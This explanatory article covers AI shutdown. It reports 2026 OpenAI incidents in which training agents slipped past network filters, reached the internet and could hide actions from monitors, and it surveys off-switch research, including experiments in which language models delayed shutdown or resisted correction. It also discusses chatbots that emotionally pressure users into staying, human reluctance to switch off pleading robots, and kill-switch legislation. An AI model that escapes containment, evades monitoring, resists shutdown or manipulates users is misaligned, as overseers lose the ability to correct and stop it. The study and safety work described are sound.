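The 30-minute rule is the cheapest here only while damage builds up fairly slowly. The two real incidents run for a total of one hour under that rule, so pausing at every alert becomes cheaper once the damage exceeds $880,000 an hour. Half an hour is also too long to wait if an agent can do something irreversible within minutes.

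The example also assumes that somebody responds to each alert. If staff miss one of the two real alerts for five and a half hours, the total under the 30-minute rule rises from $300,000 to $1.3 million. OpenAI is therefore working on a system that ends a test automatically if nobody responds within a short time. This works like a watchdog timer, except that it waits for a response from staff instead of a signal from the software.

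For Astra, a more capable model that took no part in the July attack, OpenAI went further and let the monitoring system stop suspicious activity by itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns customers that this may interrupt legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. In ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, users may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the company's programming interface stops. Stopping a customer's agent can be unsafe if, for example, it is halfway through moving a database, whereas a training run can usually resume from a saved version after an unnecessary pause.

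Monitoring also takes a lot of computing. Simple detectors check every token the model produces and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. The extra computing seems justified if the system detects an attack before it starts. OpenAI says that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. However, OpenAI made this estimate itself and in hindsight, and it is easier to build a monitor that catches a known attack than one that catches a new attack.

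### The automatic stop that failed

The new arrangements failed on 20 September. An agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's network filter and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. An alert reached a human reviewer, but the expected automatic stop did not happen. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes OpenAI as saying that this caused confusion about whether the run should have stopped. Staff stopped the run manually about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert, five times the 30-minute limit.

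TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) called this a failed kill switch. In factory robot terminology, it was a dangerous failure. It may also have delayed the staff who were supposed to act. When a run continues after it should have been stopped automatically, staff can reasonably wonder whether the system has classified the activity as harmless. A clear instruction to stop the run by hand whenever the automatic stop fails would remove that doubt.

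OpenAI had a safety case for the run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses safety cases for deploying AI systems, but OpenAI applied the idea to a model still in training. Its safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false. The second seems to have held, but an alert provides little protection if nothing then stops the run. A safety case for continuing to train such a model should therefore also include evidence that the stop mechanism works and a measurement of how long it takes to stop the run.

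### Pausing and restarting the training

OpenAI has paused work on its models several times since the summer. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an earlier pause in internal access to a model built for long tasks, which had failed in ways the company's tests had missed. Right after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on research computers where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each kind of work separately before allowing it to resume.

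On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported a pause in Astra's development. Eleven days later, OpenAI announced that it had suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen and test its research environments and extend its monitoring. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, then restarted it under new security requirements. Fortune (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of development over safety concerns, though the company said the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident specifically.

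After the September failure, OpenAI abandoned the affected model and paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and after attacking its own systems in further tests. OpenAI noted that its training had already penalised this behaviour correctly, so abandoning the model was a cautious choice. The decision suggests that the company no longer trusted the penalty to remove the behaviour.

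The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. Eleven days earlier was 20 September, the day of the incident, but *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the decision to halt development to 25 September. The wider pause may therefore have lasted less than a week.

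OpenAI prepared this restart better than the one in July. Before 7 July, responders had mainly closed the routes they knew about. In September, the company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. Before resuming, OpenAI fixed these flaws, restricted the network further and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It also added two independent blocks against the route used on 20 September, either of which would have been enough.

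Most of the evidence that the repairs work still comes from OpenAI. It says its tests found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors, but a harder route may exist. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, separately found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the two organisations it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Condon reports that OpenAI expects to have to pause again.

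### Stand-down drills

Operators can check whether a stop function works before they need it. Homeland Security Newswire proposes a *stand-down drill*, in which an organisation orders its agents to stop and then checks that they can no longer access any system and have stopped all activity. It argues that agents should have no access to an organisation's systems until they pass. The agents must take the drill as a team, because tests of single agents can miss what a group can do, as the July attack showed.

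A thorough drill would cover all six items in the table above. Testers could give the order while the agents are busy, try the agents' old credentials afterwards, and wait to see whether a queued job starts a new agent. They should also time each step and run a trial with the automatic stop disabled, so that staff have to notice the problem and end the run by hand. Such a drill might have exposed the confusion of 20 September before a real agent did.

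A few successful drills prove less than one might hope. If a stop fails with probability p at each attempt, the chance that n drills in a row all succeed is

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

A stop that fails one time in ten has about a 4 per cent chance of passing thirty drills in a row. Thirty flawless drills therefore make a failure rate above one in ten unlikely, but they can't rule out a rate of one in fifty. To make a rate above one in a hundred equally unlikely, an organisation would need about 300 flawless drills. Makers of factory robots can calculate a failure rate from data on standard components, but agents and their software change so often that drill results soon go out of date. An organisation should repeat the drills after every major change to the model, its tools or its permissions.

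Agents might also behave differently in a drill than in a real emergency, especially if they can tell the two apart. The drill should therefore test controls that work without the agent's cooperation, such as revoking credentials and cutting the connection to the model. The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill described by Rep. Lieu's office, followed incidents of this kind. Researchers also study whether a model has any reason to accept shutdown.

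## Designing a system that accepts being switched off

Cutting off an agent's access can fail because of something the agent has already done, so some researchers are trying to design systems with no reason to interfere.

Giving a system a goal can lead it to resist being switched off. A robot whose goal is to fetch coffee fails if somebody switches it off halfway. In the words of the computer scientist Stuart Russell, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". If the robot's software compares plans by how likely each is to deliver the coffee, a plan that also disables the off switch can score better than one that leaves the switch alone. This can happen without anyone programming an instinct for self-preservation.

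Researchers use the term *shutdown problem* for the problem of designing a system that shuts down when somebody presses a button, neither prevents nor causes the button press, and otherwise does its job well. The last requirement makes the problem hard, because a system with no goals would be easy to switch off but would do nothing useful.

According to Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), some language models have interfered with shutdown in tests, but clearer instructions greatly reduced or ended this in the most thorough experiment so far. *ShutdownMod* (2026) offers a way to turn any record of an agent's work into another shutdown test.

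Thorstad, a philosopher, also doubts the general argument. He argues that a system can have several goals, and one of them may be to respect what people ask. He compares this to a dog with something foul in its mouth. The dog would rather eat it than not, but once its owner says "drop it", the dog would rather drop it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticises a mathematical argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues that most goals favour avoiding shutdown, on the grounds that a result about most possible goals is weak evidence of how a particular system will behave. These objections weaken the claim that capable systems will generally resist shutdown, but they don't show that a given system will accept it.

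### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that aims only to benefit a human but is unsure what the human wants. The robot can act at once without asking the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off.

Suppose the robot is about to clear out a storeroom. It estimates a probability of 0.9 that the human wants this, which would make the action worth +10. There is a 0.1 probability that the room holds something the human needs, and then the action is worth −20. Acting at once is worth

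0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7

and switching off is worth 0. Letting the human decide is worth 9 if the human never makes a mistake, because the robot then clears the room only when it should. The extra 2 points are the expected loss that the human prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to such a human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either way.

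Real operators make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 20 × e = 9 − 11e

This is more than 7 only if e is below 2/11, or about 0.18. By its own calculation, then, the robot should defer to someone who is wrong one time in ten but bypass someone who is wrong one time in four.

The limit depends on how confident the robot is:

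| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Error rate above which the robot does better by acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 0.90 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 1.00 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is certain its action is good gains nothing from asking, and any chance of human error gives it a reason to bypass the switch. This is dangerous if the robot is overconfident. Suppose the true probability that the action is good is 0.9, but the robot calculates with 0.99. It will bypass an operator who errs 5 per cent of the time and score 7 points on average, when it would have scored about 8.5 by deferring.

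A system is sometimes right to prevent a person from switching it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not give the toddler an off switch. But a system that underestimates its operator would also deny a competent adult that control.

Of the 11 points in the formula, 9 come from stopping a good action and only 2 from allowing a bad one, so an operator who stops the robot too readily gives it a stronger reason to disable the switch than one who is too reluctant. If the operator never presses the switch, deferring is worth exactly 7, the same as acting at once. The robot then has no reason to resist, but the switch is useless.

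Making the robot as unsure as possible doesn't solve the problem. In a model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that was less certain than the evidence justified had more reason to defer but produced less value, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

The result also depends on the robot learning something from the human's decision. If the robot treated a press of the switch as random, waiting would give it only a mixture of 7 and 0. The human must also be the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself. Most importantly, their robot already aims to benefit the human, and guaranteeing that is much of what designers don't know how to do.

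Later work made the model of the human more precise. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats the robot as a player who does not know all the rules of the game. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon object that this analysis represents an irrational human as one who deliberately picks the worst option. They instead model a human with limited reasoning ability, and prove that the robot stays under such a person's supervision only if it keeps track of its uncertainty about what the person wants rather than relying on a single best guess.

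Their work also points to a weakness in how companies collect training data. Companies often ask people to choose the better of two answers without letting them say they can't compare the two. Someone forced to choose may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. This inconsistency makes the person look unreliable to the system, which, as the off-switch game shows, then has less reason to defer to them.

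### Learning rules that ignore interruptions

A system can also learn to avoid interruptions without understanding its off switch, because it earns less reward in places where people often stop it. In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied which learning rules are *safely interruptible*, meaning the system ends up behaving as if nobody had interrupted it. Two such rules are Q-learning and a modified version of SARSA.

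Both rules estimate the value of an action by trial and error, but they look ahead differently. Leaving out the usual discount for later rewards, they are:

Q-learning: value of an action = reward now + value of the best next action

SARSA: value of an action = reward now + value of the next action taken

For example, a warehouse robot can earn 10 points by taking a short corridor or 7 by going the long way round. On half its trips through the corridor, an operator makes it turn back and it earns nothing. SARSA averages these outcomes and values entering the corridor at 5, so the robot learns to take the long way, where nobody interrupts it. Q-learning values entering the corridor at 10 because it uses the best action available there, which is to carry on. The modified SARSA uses the action the robot would have chosen without the operator.

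The operator can't interrupt every trip, because the robot must sometimes travel the whole corridor to learn what the trip is worth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that Orseau and Armstrong's result requires such limits on interruptions, and that it answers a different question from theirs. Orseau and Armstrong show how to keep interruptions from distorting what a system learns, but they don't give the system a reason to keep its off switch working.

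The guarantee does not automatically extend to today's language models, because developers commonly train them with methods such as PPO. Like ordinary SARSA, these methods learn from the actions the model actually took.

### Making shutdown worth the same as carrying on

Armstrong also proposed *utility indifference*, which adds a correcting term to the system's goal so that shutdown is always worth exactly as much as carrying on. If the storeroom robot expects 7 points from carrying on, the designer credits it with 7 for being switched off, so it gains nothing by disabling the switch.

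Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues examined this approach in 2015 and found several faults. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that the robot is at best indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off, so it has no reason to leave the decision to a human. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley adds that such a robot behaves as though it were certain that nobody would ever switch it off. It has no reason to repair a broken switch, and it will start a long project even if it will almost certainly be shut down before finishing.

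Another fault is an incentive to "manage the news". Suppose the robot will soon find out whether its project is worth 10 points or nothing, with equal probability, so that the project is worth 5 on average. If the robot arranges for somebody to press the switch whenever the news is bad, the project continues only after good news. Continuing is then worth 10, and the correcting term gives the robot 10 points for shutdown as well. This arrangement doubles the robot's average score, although the robot achieves nothing more.

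Benavoli and colleagues avoid this trade-off by giving the shutdown instruction strict priority, as if obeying it were infinitely more valuable than any task. They acknowledge that this priority would be hard for a system to learn from examples of people's choices, because the value of shutting down depends on whether a person has asked for it. Infinite weight might also lead a system to neglect its work to guard against the slightest chance of missing an instruction.

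### Preferences that small changes cannot tip

With utility indifference, a small error in the correcting term again gives the robot a reason to resist or seek shutdown. Thornley wants a lack of preference that persists despite such errors. In his ice cream example, a customer could choose at random between pistachio and either plain mint or mint with chocolate chips, but always choose mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. Such preferences are *incomplete*. No set of scores can represent them, because pistachio would need the same score as both kinds of mint, whose scores must differ. In this research, "prefers" means only that a system reliably chooses one option over another, so training it to choose at random is enough to remove a preference.

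Thornley proposes training a system to have preferences only between runs of the same length, where a run is everything the system does before it is shut down. In one of his examples, training has gone wrong and the system cares only about making paperclips. Resisting shutdown costs it one paperclip but makes a longer run more likely:

| | Shutdown after step 1 | Shutdown after step 2 | Average number of paperclips |
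|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

A system that maximises the average number of paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's system compares the options separately for each length of run and ignores the fact that resisting makes the longer run more likely. It allows shutdown because doing so yields one more paperclip at both lengths. The proposal is attractive because it works even though the goal itself is wrong.

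Thornley argues that a system that chooses at random between short and long runs would still reliably avoid resisting shutdown. Outside training, every option leaves some chance of every run length, so the system compares options length by length, as in the table, and rejects the one that uses more resources. This works only if resisting uses resources, but it nearly always takes at least some time or energy.

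A more serious drawback is recklessness. Suppose a system that earns money for its user can work for $1 or steal $2. If it is still running at the next step, it earns another $100. The chance of shutdown before then is 99 per cent if it steals and 1 per cent if it works, so stealing earns $3 on average and working earns $100. The system steals anyway, because for any given length of run, stealing earns $1 more than working. Thornley replies that people can switch the system off and retrain it not to steal. That is reasonable for small harms, but it helps little if the first reckless act does irreversible damage.

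Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested the training method. Their agents collected coins on small grids, where pressing a button delayed shutdown. Each agent played the same kind of grid 32 times in a row with no memory of earlier rounds, and earned

reward = λ<sup>a − (i − 1)/k</sup> × share of the available coins collected

Here i is the number of the round, k is the number of possible run lengths, a is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length, and λ is a constant below 1. If λ is 0.9 and there are two possible lengths, an agent that chose the short run in the first two rounds gets 0.9 times the normal reward for a third short run and 1.11 times for a long one. Because the agent can't remember its earlier choices, its best policy is to choose at random.

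On new grids, agents trained with PPO in this way collected 74 per cent of the coin value available for the run length they chose, while ordinary agents collected 67 per cent. They also varied the run length, which ordinary agents hardly ever did. A language model with 3 billion weights chose the short run in 564 of 1,000 text versions of the task and the long run in the rest. A copy trained in the ordinary way delayed shutdown every time.

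The researchers then gave the language models 100 situations in which one option had a higher expected reward but reduced human oversight. The ordinary model chose that option 91 per cent of the time and the specially trained one 47 per cent, which is an improvement but close to chance. The other option was better for each length of run, so by Thornley's theory the model should have chosen it every time. The trained model had probably learned to vary its choices without learning the principle that is supposed to make it safe.

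Thorstad objects that the method makes systems less useful, because an agent will choose at random between a short run and a long one even if the long run would produce a thousand times as much. Thornley replies that such an agent can still plan ahead when every length remains possible. In his example, the agent can take $1 now, or invest and earn $3 later if it has not been shut down by then. It adds up the results for the two lengths without weighting them by probability, which gives 1 + 1 = 2 for taking the money now and 0 + 3 = 3 for investing, so it invests. Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested this, and they measured usefulness only relative to the length each agent chose, so Thorstad's objection still applies to the systems they have trained so far.

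### Systems that try to switch themselves off

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops the idea of giving a system the main goal of being shut down, which Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson also explored in a 2025 paper. The designers make this goal difficult to achieve. As long as the system can't reach the off switch, the best it can do is pursue a second goal, useful work. If it becomes more capable than anyone expected, it switches itself off.

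A system whose goal is to be switched off might cause trouble until somebody does it. Conitzer lists other harmful routes, such as destroying everything around it or first creating more AI systems to ensure that the shutdown succeeds. He proposes making the harmless route the easiest one. The system runs inside two nested enclosures, with the off switch between them. The inner enclosure is deliberately weak, so that a system with any dangerous ability can get out and reach the switch. For example, if designers fear unrestricted internet access, they can set up a web page that shuts the system down when it visits.

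This answers the objection only if designers think of every dangerous ability in advance. Conitzer's informal proof also assumes that before building a dangerous system, developers will test one that can reach the switch, that this system will press the switch immediately, and that the developers will then stop building stronger systems. He doubts the last assumption, because a company that has just lost a useful system may strengthen the inner enclosure and start the system again. That would fail the sixth condition for a reset that removes the danger, since the company would not have dealt with what the shutdown had revealed.

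A system might also take years to find a way to reach its switch, and turning itself off then could harm people who have come to depend on it. Conitzer therefore prefers locks that a system can open either at once or never.

### Accepting a memory wipe or new goals

A system that accepts a pause may still have a reason to avoid retraining. If a machine makes 100 paperclips a day and has 100 days left, a one-day pause reduces its total output by 1 per cent. Retraining it on the first day to make staples eliminates nearly all of its paperclip output. Soares and colleagues therefore defined a *corrigible* system as one that tolerates attempts to alter it as well as attempts to turn it off. Thornley deliberately addresses only shutdown.

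In the off-switch game, an uncertain robot has reason to accept a correction to its goal from a reliable person, because the correction is useful information. A memory wipe makes the robot easier to switch off, but the robot has reason to avoid it because, by its own calculation, the wipe destroys useful knowledge. For example, if stored notes about the human have raised the robot's confidence from 0.90 to 0.99, erasing them raises the error rate it will tolerate from 2 per cent back to 18 per cent.

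Thornley's proposal defines shutdown as receiving a specific signal, so a robot that is neutral about shutdown still takes care not to be hit by a car. By the same definition, retraining a running system without the signal could count as damage to avoid. An operator should therefore shut the system down before changing it.

Accepting shutdown may not be enough if training has left the system with a goal about the world after its own shutdown. The system could then accept the shutdown but first leave notes for its retrained successor. A wipe would have to erase those notes before the successor started.

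Thorstad describes a follow-up by Google DeepMind researchers in which three models stopped interfering with shutdown after being told that shutting down would let a more capable system replace them. At least in that task, the models did not resist being wiped and replaced more than being paused. But Cullen and colleagues cite other experiments in which models resisted correction as well as shutdown. Developers therefore need to test pauses, memory wipes and retraining separately, because a system that passes one test could fail another.

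## People who hesitate to switch a machine off

The second of the six conditions for a reset that removes the danger is that someone gives the order. Even a system that would accept shutdown keeps running if nobody does. Operators might not give the order because they haven't noticed the danger or because stopping the machine is expensive. Some people also hesitate because switching off a machine that talks or moves feels wrong to them. Psychologists have measured this reluctance by asking volunteers to switch off robots that plead to stay on.

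### Experiments with pleading robots

*Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment with 49 people, most of them connected with a Dutch university. Each played Mastermind, a game of guessing a hidden colour code, for eight minutes with the iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with a movable face. The robot gave some players good suggestions and others poor ones. It either asked politely before making a suggestion or insisted that it was its turn.

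The researchers told the players beforehand that switching the robot off would erase its memory and personality forever. After the game, an experimenter gave the order by walkie-talkie and the robot began to beg. Its speech slowed down as the player turned the dial. The researchers excluded 11 people because of a software error or irregularities in the procedure. The other 38 all switched the robot off, although nobody pressed them to do so once the pleading began. On average, they took this many seconds from the order until the dial was fully off:

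| | Insistent robot | Polite robot |
|---|---|---|
| Poor suggestions | 11.8 | 17.7 |
| Good suggestions | 15.3 | 34.5 |

Turning the dial took less than two seconds on average, so nearly all of this time was hesitation. But the longest average comes from only eight people, and their times varied so much that the true average could plausibly be from about 15 to 54 seconds. Bartneck recalled in a KAZU radio report (2013) that people argued with the robot and apologised to it before switching it off.

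Every robot in that experiment pleaded, so the results can't show what effect the pleading had. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) compared how people treated a robot when it pleaded and when it didn't. They analysed data from 85 people, nearly all students, who spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot. Nao joked and talked about itself with some of them and kept to the task with the rest. A loudspeaker then announced: "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." In about half the sessions, Nao answered "Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared that it would not get light again.

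Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the plea left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who did not hear it. These 14 people could give more than one reason for leaving it on. Eight felt sorry for the robot, six didn't want to act against its will, three said they had been free to choose, and two were afraid of doing something wrong.

Those who did switch the robot off waited 10.0 seconds on average if it had pleaded with them and 4.7 seconds if it had not. An industrial arm moving at the reduced speed of 250 millimetres per second would travel another 1.3 metres in the extra time. The delay was longest, at 14.4 seconds, when the robot had been businesslike before the plea, and only 6.2 seconds when it had been sociable. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that a sudden show of fear from a businesslike machine confused people. A friendly manner therefore does not reliably lengthen hesitation,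 although the Mastermind experiment might suggest that it does.

People can easily decline when they are only offered the chance to switch a robot off. Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, instead told 106 students before they started to switch Nao off at the end. As they were about to do so, the robot said: "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark." Thirty-five students (33 per cent) held off, either declining or telling the experimenter that they didn't know what to do. They switched it off after the experimenter assured them that this was safe and would not harm the robot. The 33 per cent is therefore the share who needed a second instruction, and some of them may only have wanted to check.

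Őrsi and colleagues also varied the students' role. Students who had supervised the robot were not significantly more likely to switch it off than those who had worked with it as equals, but they were quicker to reject its plea.

Even a machine without a face can produce such reactions. In *It was Tragic*, Oberlender and Erel (2025) had 40 students sort screws while an industrial arm made movements that suggested interest. They then asked the students to switch it off. For half of the students, all the motors cut out at once, and 17 of these 20 described the stop in terms of death. For the other 20, the arm first folded up slowly, and only three described this negatively.

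The slow folding also made the arm seem more likeable and more intelligent, and Bartneck's players took longest to switch off a robot that seemed agreeable and clever. A gentler shutdown could therefore make people slower to switch the arm off next time, though the folding experiment did not measure hesitation. The slow folding is also unsuitable for an emergency stop, because the arm needs time and power to fold.

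### Chatbots that put pressure on users

Recent studies of language models have examined a related pressure to continue a conversation. *See You Later, Alligator*, a 2025 study of a robot that used a language model to make small talk, found that some participants felt obliged to respond. Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025) reports that some companion chatbots use emotional pressure when a user says goodbye, for example by implying that the user needs permission to leave. Researchers tested six such tactics and found that users stayed longer and exchanged more messages when a chatbot used any of them. Five of the six companies studied used such tactics.

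The result is relevant to shutdown because these users had already decided to stop, although leaving a conversation does not switch anything off and some users reacted to the pressure with anger. A language model can also adapt its pleas to what a person has just said, whereas Nao had one fixed sentence.

### Operators with something to lose

The robot experiments don't show how often a trained operator would fail to stop a dangerous machine. Most of the participants were untrained students, and the robots were harmless, so nothing bad would happen if they stayed on. Someone who saw a robot arm swinging towards a colleague would have a strong reason to press the button, and would probably press it faster.

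A trained operator also has reasons to wait that these students did not. The evidence for those reasons comes from single incidents, such as the US commanders' fear of shutting down a Patriot battery by accident and the confusion at OpenAI when an automatic stop failed, so it can't show how common each reason is.

False alarms also make operators hesitate to switch a machine off. If two in a hundred severe alerts are real, an operator who ignores every alert is right 98 per cent of the time, and may take that record as evidence of good judgement.

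The operator's own interests can also differ from the company's. Suppose a stop costs a factory $20,000 in lost production and an accident would cost $2 million. The factory should stop the machine whenever the chance of an accident exceeds

$20,000 ÷ $2,000,000 = 1 per cent

Now suppose a mistaken stop costs the operator a reprimand, which the operator would pay $1,000 to avoid, while an accident would cost the operator personally $10,000. Stopping is then worthwhile for the operator only above

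$1,000 ÷ ($1,000 + $10,000) ≈ 9 per cent

Between 1 and 9 per cent, the factory needs the machine stopped, but the operator has a reason to wait. Removing the reprimand removes that reason. The operator may then stop the machine too often, but the factory can review mistaken stops and correct whatever misled the operator, such as an oversensitive alarm.

### The moral objection to erasing a system

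Some reluctance may be justified, especially if a shutdown ends in erasure, which can destroy something people value. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) examined online posts by people who had lost a companion chatbot. Those who thought of it as a partner or family member often used the language of bereavement, while those who treated it as a service complained about its quality.

Erasure might also harm the system itself, if it has interests. No accepted test can show whether it does. A system's pleas are poor evidence, because researchers scripted Nao's pleas and language models learn from text in which people plead for their lives.

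In November 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made a commitment that addresses both concerns. It promised to keep the weights of every model it releases to the public or uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models when it retires them and to keep a report. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

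Anthropic wants to avoid closing off options irreversibly. Its *Model deprecations* lists the disadvantages of retiring a model: users have to switch to another version, researchers can no longer run comparisons, and retirement brings risks to safety and to the model's welfare. Only the welfare risk depends on the model having interests, so keeping the weights is reasonable even to someone who is sure the model has none.

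Keeping a model's weights is also cheap. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, which would cost $40 a month to store at an assumed monthly price of $20 per terabyte. Keeping a model available to the public is much more expensive because Anthropic needs computers ready to run it, and the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models.

Critics think such measures treat software too much like a person, as The Decoder's headline *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* suggests. According to the article, Anthropic is uncertain about Claude's moral status and calls its approach precautionary. A reader of AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter described current models as a "stateless bag of floating point numbers", copied and then ended a billion times a day. If ending a copy were a serious harm, ordinary use would cause that harm constantly, and retiring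 the model would add little.

Another comment compared the models to people with severe amnesia, who also cannot form lasting memories. This is a fair reply to the objection that models are "stateless", since a lack of lasting memory doesn't prove a lack of interests, but it gives no reason to think that models have interests. The sceptic's argument is strong against treating every shutdown as a death, but weaker against keeping the weights, because deleting the last copy, unlike ending a conversation, is irreversible.

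### Pausing a system and keeping a copy

An operator can avoid much of the moral objection by pausing a system and preserving its state. If somebody later finds that the system had interests, or misses it, the operator can start it again. A mistaken stop also does less harm if it can be reversed, which should make the decision easier.

Preserved weights are not enough to restore a particular assistant, however, because its saved memories, files and instructions are stored separately. A user who has lost a companion may care more about those than about the model. To preserve them, a company has to keep personal conversations for years, which some users will not want.

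The promise also lasts only as long as the company does, as Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*. He welcomes it but suggests arranging for somebody else to take over the weights. If a system has an interest in running, it may gain little from being stored unless someone restarts it. A reader commenting on the article proposes restarting old models from time to time, but another objects that this would have most of the costs of running them permanently.

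The problem is more serious when the stored state is itself dangerous. A poisoned memory can cause the same harm again if somebody restores it, and thieves could copy weights that contain hazardous knowledge. An operator can remove the faulty state from the running system and keep one copy offline for investigators, much as Spirit's engineers saved their evidence before the wipe. If even an offline copy is too dangerous, the operator must weigh a known risk to people against an uncertain harm to the system, and erasing the state is easier to defend than keeping it.

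Preserving the state may not remove people's reluctance either. Bartneck told Popular Science that people hesitate especially when a robot would lose its memory or personality. Yet all the players in his experiment switched the robot off despite the threat of permanent erasure. In the later experiments, about a third of the people who heard Nao's plea left it on, at least at first, although nobody had told them that it would lose anything. The experiments differ in too many ways to settle the matter. A direct test would give two groups the same order to switch a robot off and tell only one of them that its memory was safe.

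### Making it easier to stop

The students in the experiment by Őrsi and colleagues needed only a few words from the person in charge to overcome their reluctance. Horstmann and colleagues describe another experiment, modelled on Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, in which every participant gave a robot what they believed was the maximum electric shock while an experimenter urged them on, despite feeling uncomfortable. Clear authority can evidently have this effect, but the person in charge may be absent in an emergency. A company should therefore name the people who may stop a system and tell them in advance that they don't need anyone's permission.

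Those people also need practice with the controls. People had to hold down Nao's button to switch the robot off, and a short press only produced a status report. Of the 71 people who tried to switch it off, 36 managed it at the first attempt and 11 needed help, although the experimenter had explained the button earlier in the session. A stand-down drill would reveal such a problem, especially if the usual operator takes part instead of the engineer who built the system.

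Practice may matter most with humanoid robots. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, showed 201 people videos of robots being physically mistreated and found that a humanlike appearance determined whether viewers gave the robots moral consideration. The study did not involve switching a robot off, but a humanoid that crumples when it loses power could look even more like a dying person than the industrial arm did.

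Designers can remove the plea altogether, but for language models this requires a test that distinguishes pleading from ordinary politeness. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) contains a scoring rule that could serve as one. A reply counts as resistance if the model argues for continued operation, tries to delay the decision, tries to make the user feel guilty or asks for a backup. It counts as acceptance if the model thanks the user, says goodbye or helps with the handover. The score depends on what the model is trying to achieve, not on its tone, so a calm, polite attempt to postpone the shutdown still counts as resistance.

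Such a rule could also suppress useful warnings if applied too strictly. An operator needs to know if a robot is holding a load or an agent is halfway through moving a database. The system can show this on a status display at all times, so it does not need to issue a warning when somebody reaches for the switch. The stop should take effect whether or not anyone reads the display.

Training a model never to plead against shutdown could also hide a sign that it has interests, if it has any. Interviews like Anthropic's let a company ask a model about its preferences when nobody is trying to stop a dangerous process.

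## Laws that require an off switch

AI companies now mostly decide for themselves whether their models can be shut down and who may order a shutdown. US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. The bill would require large AI companies to have a way to shut down their models and would let the federal government order them to use it. An outside order could help when shutting down a model would be expensive for the company but the danger is mainly to other people.

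### Who would need a switch

The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company has duties under the bill if it operates such a system or a product that incorporates one, offers it to others through a hosted service or programming interface, and earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts personal, academic and non-commercial uses.

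Because the revenue test uses the previous year's revenue, a new company could launch a model in January, earn $2 billion by December and have no duty to keep an off switch until the following January. An established company probably wouldn't get this grace period for a new model, since its older models would already bring it under the law. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, would have to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, and could use those updates to close the gap.

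A company that builds its product on somebody else's model can also qualify. It can disconnect its own customers but can't stop a model that runs on another company's computers.

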